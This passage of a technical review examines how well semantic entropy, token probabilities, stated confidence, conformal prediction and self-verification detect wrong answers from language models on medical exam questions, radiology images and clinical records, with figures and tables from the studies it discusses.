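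This version, called discrete semantic entropy, counts the answers in each group. The original version also weights each answer by its token probabilities, which some commercial services don't reveal. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

The grouping step requires more judgement than the arithmetic. "Amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day" entails "amoxicillin", but not the reverse, so the software would put them in separate groups. Separating them is useful if the reader needs the dose, but can cause a false alarm if the question was only which drug to give. In a general-knowledge example, the software separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

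Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models, now several generations old, and five question sets, one of them biomedical. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar score that measured only variation in wording.

### A test on specialist exam questions

*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger medical test. GPT-4o answered 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, ten times each. The questions were rewritten from multiple choice to short answer. They came from a private collection, so GPT-4o had probably not seen them in training.

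The researchers compared semantic entropy with perplexity, a score that rises as the tokens of a single answer become less probable. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62.

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the AUROC somewhat, to 0.71, presumably because the model repeated more of its errors. GPT-4o's accuracy was nearly the same at both temperatures (51% and 50%).

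Repeated sampling was useful as a warning on these questions, but it did not help GPT-4o find better answers. The answer from the largest group was right 50% of the time, compared with 51% for the answer with the lowest perplexity.

### Why the experts' grades gave a higher score

The 0.76 comes from answers that GPT-4o graded itself by comparing them with the reference answers. When three specialists graded the answers to 105 randomly chosen questions, the AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.00). Perplexity scored 0.57, close to guessing.

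Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's poor grading made semantic entropy look worse than it was. Grading errors do pull an AUROC towards 0.5. But half of the answers were right, so if the errors were random, GPT-4o would have had to misgrade about 22% of all answers to lower a true AUROC of 0.97 to 0.76, which is a high error rate for comparing short answers with a reference.

Part of the gap may arise because the specialists saw the answers already sorted into groups, next to the correct answer. A grader may be more inclined to accept ten answers when they are all in one group than when they are split into five, and this would raise the AUROC.

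Some of the grades are hard to explain otherwise. When all ten answers formed a single group, the specialists accepted the group as correct in 90% of cases, but accepted the lowest-perplexity answer from that same group in only 57%. When there were two groups, the specialists accepted the larger one in 11% of cases, while GPT-4o accepted it in 32%.

The specialists also found that the software had grouped the answers correctly for only 30% of questions. A grouping counted as correct only if all the answers in each group had the same meaning and no two groups shared a meaning. One misplaced answer out of ten would fail this strict test but might raise the entropy only from 0 to 0.14. Imperfect grouping can therefore still give a useful score, but it is surprising that such faulty groups gave a near-perfect AUROC.

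The 0.76 figure is safer to plan with because it comes from 16 times as many questions. Other specialists could grade the same answers without seeing the groups, which would show how much of the gap is real.

### Filtering answers about radiology images

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) measured how many answers a hospital would lose by using the method, which an AUROC doesn't show. They used 706 questions, each about a single image. Of these, 500 came from a public benchmark and asked about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ or the abnormality. The other 206 were hospital cases that required a diagnosis.

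GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at temperature 1.0, and each model then grouped its own answers. The researchers measured accuracy on one additional answer, generated at temperature 0.1, and withheld that answer if the entropy of the 15 samples was above 0.3.

Filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 it still answered. The filter withheld about 262 of the 341 wrong answers and about 110 of the 365 right ones, leaving about 79 wrong and 255 right.

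The abstract reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, but the second figure appears to be a mistake. The model was right on 76.1% of the 373 benchmark questions it still answered and on 45.2% of the 126 hospital cases, which gives 68.3% overall. The paper also reports a gain of 13.5 points, which matches that total. The table below uses 68.3%.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
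| Questions still answered | 334 of 706 (47%) | 499 of 706 (71%) |
| Accuracy before filtering | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 262 of 341 (77%) | 161 of 319 (50%) |
| Right answers withheld | 110 of 365 (30%) | 46 of 387 (12%) |

Even with the higher figure, the filter caught only about half of GPT-4.1's errors. The same threshold affected the two models differently because GPT-4.1's answers varied less, although it was only slightly more accurate. A hospital that upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept the threshold would have let more answers through, and a larger share of them would have been wrong. Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each model.

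Much of GPT-4o's gain came from dropping the harder kinds of question. Of the 334 questions it still answered, 294 asked only about the type of scan, the plane or the organ. At its original accuracy for each kind of question, it would have scored about 69% on this mix. So about 18 of the 25 points came from the change in the mix, and the other 7 from separating right answers from wrong ones within each kind. A hospital could get most of the improvement without repeated sampling, by blocking the kinds of question that the model usually gets wrong.

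Unfortunately, those are the questions clinicians would most want help with. GPT-4o still answered 40 of the 331 questions about an abnormality or diagnosis, and got 18 of those 40 right.

### Unanimous and wrong

On one benchmark image, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI". All 15 samples had the same meaning, so they formed a single group and the semantic entropy was 0. No entropy threshold can catch this error without also withholding every correct answer on which all the samples agree.

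Such errors can be common when a model is bad at a task. GPT-4.1 got 12.8% of the benchmark's abnormality questions right. The filter let through 31 of its 125 answers, and 28 of them were wrong. By contrast, the specialists in the obstetrics test accepted 90% of the answers on which all ten samples agreed. Agreement shows that a model gives an answer a high probability, but how often such answers are right depends on how well the model performs on the subject. A developer has to measure how often they are right, using questions with known answers, before relying on agreement.

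Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied the use of semantic entropy in systems meant to guarantee a maximum error rate. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.83 on trivia, 0.76 on biomedical research questions and 0.70 on medical exam questions. The models answered only 17% to 23% of the medical exam questions correctly.

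The researchers then set target error rates between 5% and 30%, chose thresholds that kept errors below each target on one set of questions, and applied those thresholds to new questions. On the biomedical set, the actual error rate missed the target by an average of 11 percentage points. With one model, too many wrong answers had very low entropy, so lowering the threshold could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the system refused almost every question. Larger models may behave differently.

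More sampling from the same model does not solve this problem, but a second model can help. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on repeated errors. Adding the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from another developer, raised the AUROC to 0.88. This method requires access to both models' internal activations, which commercial services don't provide. A hospital using such services could still compare their answers, but two models can share a misconception common in their training texts.

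### Reports and other long answers

Semantic entropy works best on answers that make a single point. Two radiology reports on the same X-ray may agree on every major finding and differ on one detail, so neither entails the other. Software that compared whole reports would put nearly every report in its own group.

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks a report one sentence at a time. An image-reading model writes one report on a chest X-ray at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first report, and the method flags sentences with too little support. For MedVersa, one of the two models tested, a sentence needed support from at least six of the ten to avoid being flagged.

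RadFlag caught 28% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences, and 73% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinations. For the other model, RaDialog, the figures were 24% and 71%. The sensitivity is low partly because the researchers set the thresholds to avoid false alarms.

Deleting the flagged sentences would still have left the reports unreliable. The share of MedVersa's sentences that were hallucinations would have fallen only from 37% (522 of 1,428) to 31% (375 of the remaining 1,227).

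The method was more useful for deciding which reports a radiologist should check first. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 hallucinations, while the other 151 averaged 1.9. For RaDialog, the averages were 3.6 and 2.7.

RadFlag missed some errors because of how GPT-4 counted support. Radiologists often leave normal findings out of a report, so GPT-4 treated "no pneumothorax" (no air around the lung) as supported unless another report said there was one. If MedVersa overlooked a pneumothorax in most of the samples, RadFlag would not flag the false "no pneumothorax". GPT-4 also counted a sentence about mild heart enlargement as supported if another report called it moderate. But when it later compared the sentences with the radiologist's report, it counted the same kind of mismatch as a hallucination. RadFlag was therefore likely to miss many errors of size,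 severity and position.

GPT-4 did both the checking and the final grading, so its mistakes could have inflated the results. Its grades matched clinicians' labels for 84% of 547 sentences.

Farquhar and colleagues use a different method for long answers. Software splits the answer into single claims and, for each claim, writes questions that it would answer. The model answers each question three more times, and the software calculates the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. Asking specific questions avoids the false alarms that resampling the text itself would cause, since one version might continue with a person's family and another with their career. On 150 claims in biographies written by GPT-4, the method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

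Errors in long answers can also build on earlier ones. If a model invents a clinical trial and then describes its results, the results may vary less than the trial's name did, because the model is now continuing from text that includes the invented trial. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found this pattern in long answers on general topics from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims. When one claim is flagged, a developer could therefore also check the sentences after it, even if they look stable.

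### What repeated sampling costs

Wienholt and colleagues estimated that their method costs about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o. Generating the 15 answers cost $0.11. Grouping them cost $0.61 because the software compared every answer with every other in both directions (15 × 14 = 210 checks). Most of these checks can run at the same time, so the whole process took about 6 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for one answer.

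Developers can make the grouping much cheaper by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group, as Farquhar and colleagues do. If all 15 answers agree, this takes 28 checks instead of 210 and would cost about 8 cents at the same price per check. A small model trained to detect entailment can also do the comparisons, although it may be less reliable on clinical language.

Phillips and colleagues tested a simple classifier that avoids repeated sampling by estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal activations before the model writes its answer. On the medical exam questions, its average AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy itself. The classifier also requires training examples and access to the model's activations.

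### When the developer can't set the temperature

All of these methods need answers that can vary, and some services don't let developers choose the temperature. Sampling still works if the service's fixed temperature produces enough variation, but developers can't raise it when the answers are too similar. The best temperature also differs between models. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues used 0.5 for MedVersa's extra reports and 5.0 for RaDialog's, after checking which values gave varied but readable text.

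Rewording the question is another way to get varied answers. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined paraphrased questions with an improved way of grouping the answers. This detected errors better than established methods on two sets of general-knowledge questions. But a model can repeat an error across phrasings, as Gemma 2 did on many exam questions.

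Developers who vary the prompt also need a way to compare the answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* uses five prompts, each for a different style of diagnostic reasoning. It converts the answers to embeddings, averages them for each prompt and measures how similar the averages are. This reasonably tests whether the choice of prompt changes the overall content, but averaging can hide disagreement between runs of the same prompt. Embeddings may also miss small but important differences, such as that between the mutations G12C and G12D.

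Rewording is riskier in medicine than in trivia, because a paraphrase can change the clinical question. If "chest pain on exertion" becomes "chest pain", a different answer may be correct, but the software would count the difference as a sign of error. Someone with clinical knowledge needs to check a sample of the paraphrases before the developer relies on the score.

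## Can a model's confidence score tell right answers from wrong ones?

Asking a question 10 or 15 times adds cost and delay, so developers would rather have a score that comes with a single answer. They can use the probabilities the model gave its tokens, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. On US licensing-exam questions, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when the probability of its answer was above a cutoff, and 66% of the time when it was below. Stated percentages work much worse. In a test of 12 models, the average stated confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

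### Where the scores come from

Some services return the probability of each token along with the answer. Suppose an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is 0.73. To get the perplexity, the software multiplies the three probabilities (0.36), takes the cube root because there are three tokens (0.71), and divides 1 by the result, which gives 1.41. If the model were certain of every token, the perplexity would be 1. Another score, G-NLL, is the negative natural logarithm of the product (here 1.02), so it tends to rise with the length of the answer.

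Confidence scores based on token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a model is sure of a diagnosis but equally likely to write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction", the first token gets a probability of only about 50%. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before any test. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter.

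A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100 along with its answer. In the two-step version, the model answers first, and the software then sends back the question and answer and asks for a rating. Either way, the model writes the number as it writes any other text, and the number is not calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

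### A good ranking with the wrong percentages

As an example of how far ranking and calibration can differ, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 35 | 14.0 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 80 | 16.0 |
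| All | 100 | 64 | 64% | | 31.6 |

The expected calibration error is the sum of the last column, 31.6 points, or 0.316. The AUROC is 0.86 (counting ties as half), because right answers usually have higher confidence than wrong ones. If the developer relabeled 99% as 95%, 95% as 60% and 90% as 10%, the calibration error on these questions would fall to 0 and the AUROC would stay at 0.86. A model that gave every answer 64% confidence would also have a calibration error of 0, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Real scores take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, usually 10 or 15 of equal width, before calculating the calibration error.

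Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found both patterns in small open models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 56% of 2,816 English exam questions correctly, but gave its chosen option an average probability of 95%. Mariya corrected the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides their logarithms by a single number. For Qwen that number was 8.7, which would turn a 99-to-1 preference between two options into 63 to 37. The calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.07, but the AUROC, based on the gap between the top two options, stayed at 0.73.

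Jais-adapted-7B, a model built for Arabic, answered 31% of Arabic questions correctly. Scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.31 to 0.04, but its AUROC was only 0.58. After scaling, its confidence was close to 30% on nearly every question, which matched its accuracy but gave a reader almost no way to pick out the errors.

### Token probabilities on exam questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 US licensing-exam questions. Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC ranging from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The AUROC for stated confidence was lower in every model, ranging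 from 0.51 to 0.70.

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so in 1,000 such questions it would get 890 right and 110 wrong. Withholding every answer with a confidence score below the best cutoff would remove about 96 of the wrong answers and 187 of the right ones. That would leave 72% of the questions answered, and the error rate among those answers would be 2%, down from 11% without the cutoff.

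A hospital would probably get somewhat worse results, because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on these same questions. The best cutoff was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o it rounded to 100%, so the software has to distinguish a probability of, say, 99.6% from one of 99.99%. Some systems, such as CHECK, feed token probabilities into a trained classifier instead of applying a single cutoff.

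The method also works better on short answers and requires access to token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 70B, the perplexity of the whole reply had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the answer letter alone. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of a similar test for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues found that written reasoning can weaken the signal even when the probabilities are available.

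### Stated confidence in clinical answers

The averages of 76.1% and 74.4% come from Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*. They used 655 questions from five specialties, each in three wordings, and asked the models to rate their confidence in each of the four options. Llama 3 70B had the largest difference in confidence, 59.5% when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

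Overconfidence was common but not universal in this test. GPT-4o was underconfident, with an average confidence of 63% but an accuracy of 74%. The models had to divide 100% among four options, which may have lowered their confidence scores.

Other formats show overconfidence more clearly. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a test on the Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o gave a high confidence score to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* looked at the most serious errors in answers written for patients. Overall, the models made 88.4% of these errors with high confidence, ranging from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

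Rewording the prompt does not seem to solve the problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared several prompts on questions about medical images, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No prompt consistently improved calibration, and confidence based on repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence.

Newer models have smaller calibration errors. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) used the two-step method on 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

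| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Part of this improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that stated 95% every time and was right 91% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.04, lower than any in the table, and an AUROC of 0.5. So the calibration errors don't show that GPT-5 tends to give lower confidence scores to its wrong answers. The prompt was also confusing, because it asked the models to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant certain.

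The average error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of the gap within each bin is due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain all of a threefold difference.

### Diagnosis and treatment in free text

Clinicians rarely give a model four options to choose from. An earlier comparison used open-ended questions on diagnosis and treatment from licensing exams, case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and scenarios written by hospital doctors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B answered them, and physicians graded the answers. The researchers tested token probabilities, two-step stated confidence and agreement among 15 sampled answers as confidence scores.

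Agreement usually separated right from wrong answers best. For GPT-4, its best version had an AUROC of 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.71 on treatment. Stated confidence was almost always too high. Token probabilities often had an AUROC below 0.7, far lower than Bentegeac and colleagues found for single-letter answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This difference fits the idea that token probabilities are less informative when a model can word its answer freely.

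Calibration depended on how agreement was measured. Similarity scores based on the answers' embeddings ranked answers well, but nearly all fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so they could not be read as the percentage chance that an answer was right. When GPT-4 instead counted how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one, the AUROC was slightly lower, but the share of matching answers was closer to the real accuracy. A hospital with a few hundred graded cases could use them to rescale the embedding scores; otherwise, it would do better to count matches.

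Nearly every confidence score worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. One likely reason is that a patient usually has one main diagnosis but may have several acceptable treatments. A model that alternates between two reasonable drugs looks unsure, and the answer key lists only one of them as correct.

### Eleven specialties and six question types

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended this comparison to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, of which six were general-purpose, two were trained for reasoning and two for biomedicine. Of the 1,810 exam questions they used, 870 covered six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and 940 covered five less common fields, such as clinical psychology and occupational therapy. Llama 3.1 70B sorted the questions by type (diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure or other), and its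 labels matched a human's on 94 of 100 questions.

The models wrote an answer that included the letter of an option. To calculate semantic entropy, the researchers drew ten answers per question, shuffled the options each time and grouped the answers by the option chosen.

Average token probability and G-NLL were poor at ranking and calibration for most models. Two-step stated confidence improved with model size but still did worse than semantic entropy, which did best overall. Bentegeac and colleagues got a good result from token probabilities, which is consistent with this poor one because they scored only one letter, while Testoni and Calixto scored the wording of a whole answer.

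Errors were sometimes easier to detect in less accurate models. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC for semantic entropy, although its calibration was among the worst. In a rerun at temperature 1.0, it answered only 42% of questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.87. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that small models make more of the errors that vary between samples. Larger models make fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors look like confident right answers.

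Reliability also varied with the type of question. Definitions were the easiest for most models, and procedures were among the hardest. OpenBioLLM 70B, a biomedical model, was the most accurate on procedures (71.5%) but had the worst calibration and ranking there. Confidence generally separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the types of question where models made more errors.

Testoni and Calixto also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, with semantic entropy only. The table shows five of the eleven fields for GPT-4.1.

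| Field | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in cardiology and gastroenterology, but errors were much easier to detect in cardiology. These differences are rough estimates because GPT-4.1 made few errors. Its 0.95 in clinical psychology, for example, comes from 106 questions, of which it answered about six incorrectly.

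Every model scored between 27% and 35% in speech-language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. Scores this uniform might reflect faults in the answer key as well as missing knowledge. The excellent calibration the paper reports for the OpenAI models is also hard to accept. Its measure averages the calibration error and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a model is right 31% of the time and its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, its Brier score should be at least about 0.21 and the average at least 0.11, but the paper reports an average of 0.016.

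### Clues in the written reasoning

Testoni and Calixto tried a score for the two reasoning models that takes less computation because it avoids repeated sampling. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the written reasoning. They then trained a simple regression on 40% of the questions to estimate the chance that an answer was right from these three counts, and tested it on the other 60%.

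| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B: AUROC | Calibration error | s1.1-32B: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| G-NLL | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.773 | 0.128 |
| Reasoning features | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.769 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |

The features clearly improved the ranking for DeepSeek but not for s1.1, where G-NLL did just as well. The features' low calibration error is less impressive because only this method learned from graded answers.

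Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers in both models. The word "wait" was associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek but right answers in s1.1, so a developer would have to fit the regression separately for each model. The method also requires the full reasoning text, which many commercial services hide.

### A set of answers instead of a score

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a number. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, often 90%, and uses questions with known answers to set a threshold. Testoni and Calixto used a version based on repeated sampling:

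1. For each calibration question, the software asks the model 20 times. If 17 answers pick the right option, the question's score is 1 − 17/20, or 0.15.
2. The software sorts these scores and finds the value that 90% of them do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. For a new question, the software again draws 20 answers. It keeps each option for which 1 minus its share of the answers is at most 0.65, which means any option with at least seven votes.

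If a model answers a question 20 times, the set can include every option that gets at least seven votes. If 18 answers pick B, the set contains only B. If nine pick B, eight pick C and three pick A, the set contains B and C, which a clinician can read as doubt. If the votes split 6, 5, 5 and 4, the set is empty. The model is least sure in this last case, but software that treated only large sets as doubtful would miss it.

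Testoni and Calixto tested three 70-billion-parameter models on the six common specialties. The answer sets contained the right answer 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, 90.1% for OpenBioLLM and 85.5% for Llama 3.1. With 870 questions, Llama's shortfall is too large to be due to chance. Its sets averaged 1.08 options, so they were little more than the single answer it would normally give.

### What the 90% assumes

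The guarantee holds if the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning they are as alike as random draws from one pool. Mariya met this condition by splitting the same question sets at random, and the share of answer sets containing the right answer came within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 tests. A hospital can't split its past and future patients at random. If it calibrates on adults and then opens a children's clinic, the 90% guarantee doesn't extend to the children. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *SConU* that there is then no limit on how often the answer sets can miss the right answer.

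Because the guarantee covers only the average, it can also hold when the sets fail for a group that was present all along. If 90% of patients are adults and the rest are children, sets that contain the right answer for 92% of adults and 72% of children still have an overall rate of 90%.

A developer can set a separate threshold for each group. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes setting one for each class of answer, and also warns against removing the model's mistakes from the calibration questions, which would break the guarantee. Separate thresholds require enough graded cases from every group, and a hospital has none for a group it has just begun to treat.

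Sets that meet the target can still be too large to be useful. At a 90% target, Qwen's sets for English questions contained 63% of the options on average, and only 23% of the sets contained a single option. Jais's sets for Arabic questions contained 89% of the options, hardly better than the 90% that would be needed to meet the target by choosing options at random.

### Letting the model decline

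Developers can also give the model an explicit way to decline. Machcha and colleagues added an "abstain" option to medical exam questions. In some versions, they also used GPT-4.1-mini to remove details needed to find the answer, so abstaining was the sensible choice.

Offering an option to abstain made most models abstain more and increased their measured uncertainty. Removing important details had much less effect, although the increase was largest when the researchers did both. The small effect of removing details is discouraging, because a safe model should abstain mainly when important facts are missing. Worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting added little, and larger models were not consistently better. Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty by the size of conformal sets, so some of the increase in uncertainty may only reflect the extra option that could enter a set.

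Models also do poorly at recognising doubtful diagnoses in hospital records. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without special training recognised diagnostic uncertainty with 5.7% accuracy. Training raised the scores to between 59% and 66%, so a prompt alone may not be enough.

Alternatively, software can withhold answers below a confidence cutoff, which should depend on how harmful an error would be. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%. That rule fails if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Before scaling, Qwen gave more than 99% confidence on 69% of the English questions and was wrong on about a third of those, so a 90% cutoff would have let through more than half of its errors.

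A developer can instead use the scores only to rank the questions, and have the model answer those with the highest scores. When Qwen answered just the 20% of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. But it left about 2,250 questions unanswered, nearly half of which it would have got right.

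## Can a model catch its own mistakes on a second look?

In self-verification, a model reviews its answer and revises it if it finds a fault, whereas repeated sampling and confidence scores can only flag a doubtful answer. Self-verification seems to work best when the model has something to check the answer against. Three of five small models improved significantly on questions about hospital notes, which they could reread. On three sets of exam and research questions, self-verification changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction.

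### From self-critique to an outside reviewer

The main designs differ in how much the first answer can influence the review. From least to most independent, they are:

1. Self-critique: the model reads its own answer, usually with its reasoning, and looks for errors.
2. Chain-of-verification: the model turns its answer into short factual questions and answers each one separately.
3. Review by a fresh copy: the same model judges the answer in a new conversation, without the earlier reasoning.
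4. Review by a different model.

Researchers have tried such loops in medicine for several years, and *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, covers ten studies of them. In early work by Ji and colleagues, the model wrote background knowledge about a question, rated how factual it was and rewrote it where necessary. It then wrote an answer and checked that the answer agreed with the background. Because the model wrote both texts, a false answer that repeated an error in the background would have passed this check.

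### Chain-of-verification, step by step

Dhuliawala and colleagues published chain-of-verification in 2024. Suppose a user asks how patients take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis.

1. The model writes a draft: patients usually start on 7.5 mg a day, take folic acid to reduce side effects, and have regular blood tests.
2. It writes a checking question for each fact. How often do patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate? Which supplement reduces its side effects? What monitoring do they need?
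3. It answers each question without seeing the draft: once a week; folic acid; regular blood counts and tests of the liver and kidneys.
4. It compares these answers with the draft, finds that "a day" conflicts with "once a week", and corrects the draft.

The correction matters because taking methotrexate daily by mistake can be fatal. The wording of the questions also matters, because asking "Do patients take 7.5 mg a day?" would put the false detail back into the prompt, and models often accept false details in prompts.

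The method checks only what the draft contains. This draft doesn't mention that methotrexate can harm an unborn child, so none of the questions would cover that risk. The answers in the third step come from the model's memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification can therefore confirm a wrong answer, especially in specialised fields. If the model had learned a wrong starting dose, it would probably give the same dose in the draft and in the third step.

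### When recognising an error is easier than avoiding it

Some errors are obvious on rereading. In one example from *Med-HEAL*, a small medical model wrote that a patient's haemoglobin did not improve, from 9.0 to 11.6 g/dL. A reviewer needs no medical knowledge to see that the number went up. Other errors come from random sampling, as when a model occasionally outputs a dose ten times too high despite assigning it a low probability. On a second look, it will still assign the right dose a higher probability.

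A second look doesn't help if the same factual error produces both the answer and the review. Another problem with self-critique is that the model reads an argument for the answer before judging it. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, ask why a model that can correct its reasoning got it wrong in the first place.

Researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on three question sets. Each model reasoned step by step and chose an answer. A second prompt told it to act as a critical reviewer of that reasoning and either accept the answer or replace it. This process repeated until the model accepted an answer, for up to ten rounds.

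| Question set | GPT-4o, before and after review | GPT-4o-mini, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam (1,273 questions) | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| Spanish specialist exams (244) | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| Questions on PubMed abstracts (500) | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

After review, GPT-4o answered about 13 more questions correctly on the US exam and two fewer on the Spanish exams. These are net changes, so they don't show how many right answers the review changed to wrong ones. Extra rounds did not reliably help, and accuracy usually stabilized after the first few.

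The main obstacle was that GPT-4o rarely flagged problems in its own answers. On each question set, it accepted more than 85% of its first answers immediately. On the PubMed questions, it gave 146 wrong answers but flagged fewer than 75 answers in total. Even if every flagged answer was wrong, it must have accepted about half of its errors unchanged.

### Rereading the hospital record

Self-critique worked better in *Med-HEAL*, where the model still had access to the source. The study tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. Each model answered a question and then looked for the most important error in its answer. If it found one, it wrote a new answer using its diagnosis of the error and an example of a good answer about a similar patient. Finally, it compared the two answers and went back to the first if the new one seemed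 to contain more errors.

GPT-4o graded the answers against reference answers. Three medical students checked 100 of its grades, and 94 matched their majority vote. The researchers then corrected the scores for GPT-4o's grading errors.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | With self-critique | Reported gain after correction | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 53.8% | 50.8% | +2.3 points | No |
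| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9% | 81.9% | +9.0 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 90.1% | +2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 92.6% | +1.2 | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.4% | 93.4% | +1.7 | No |

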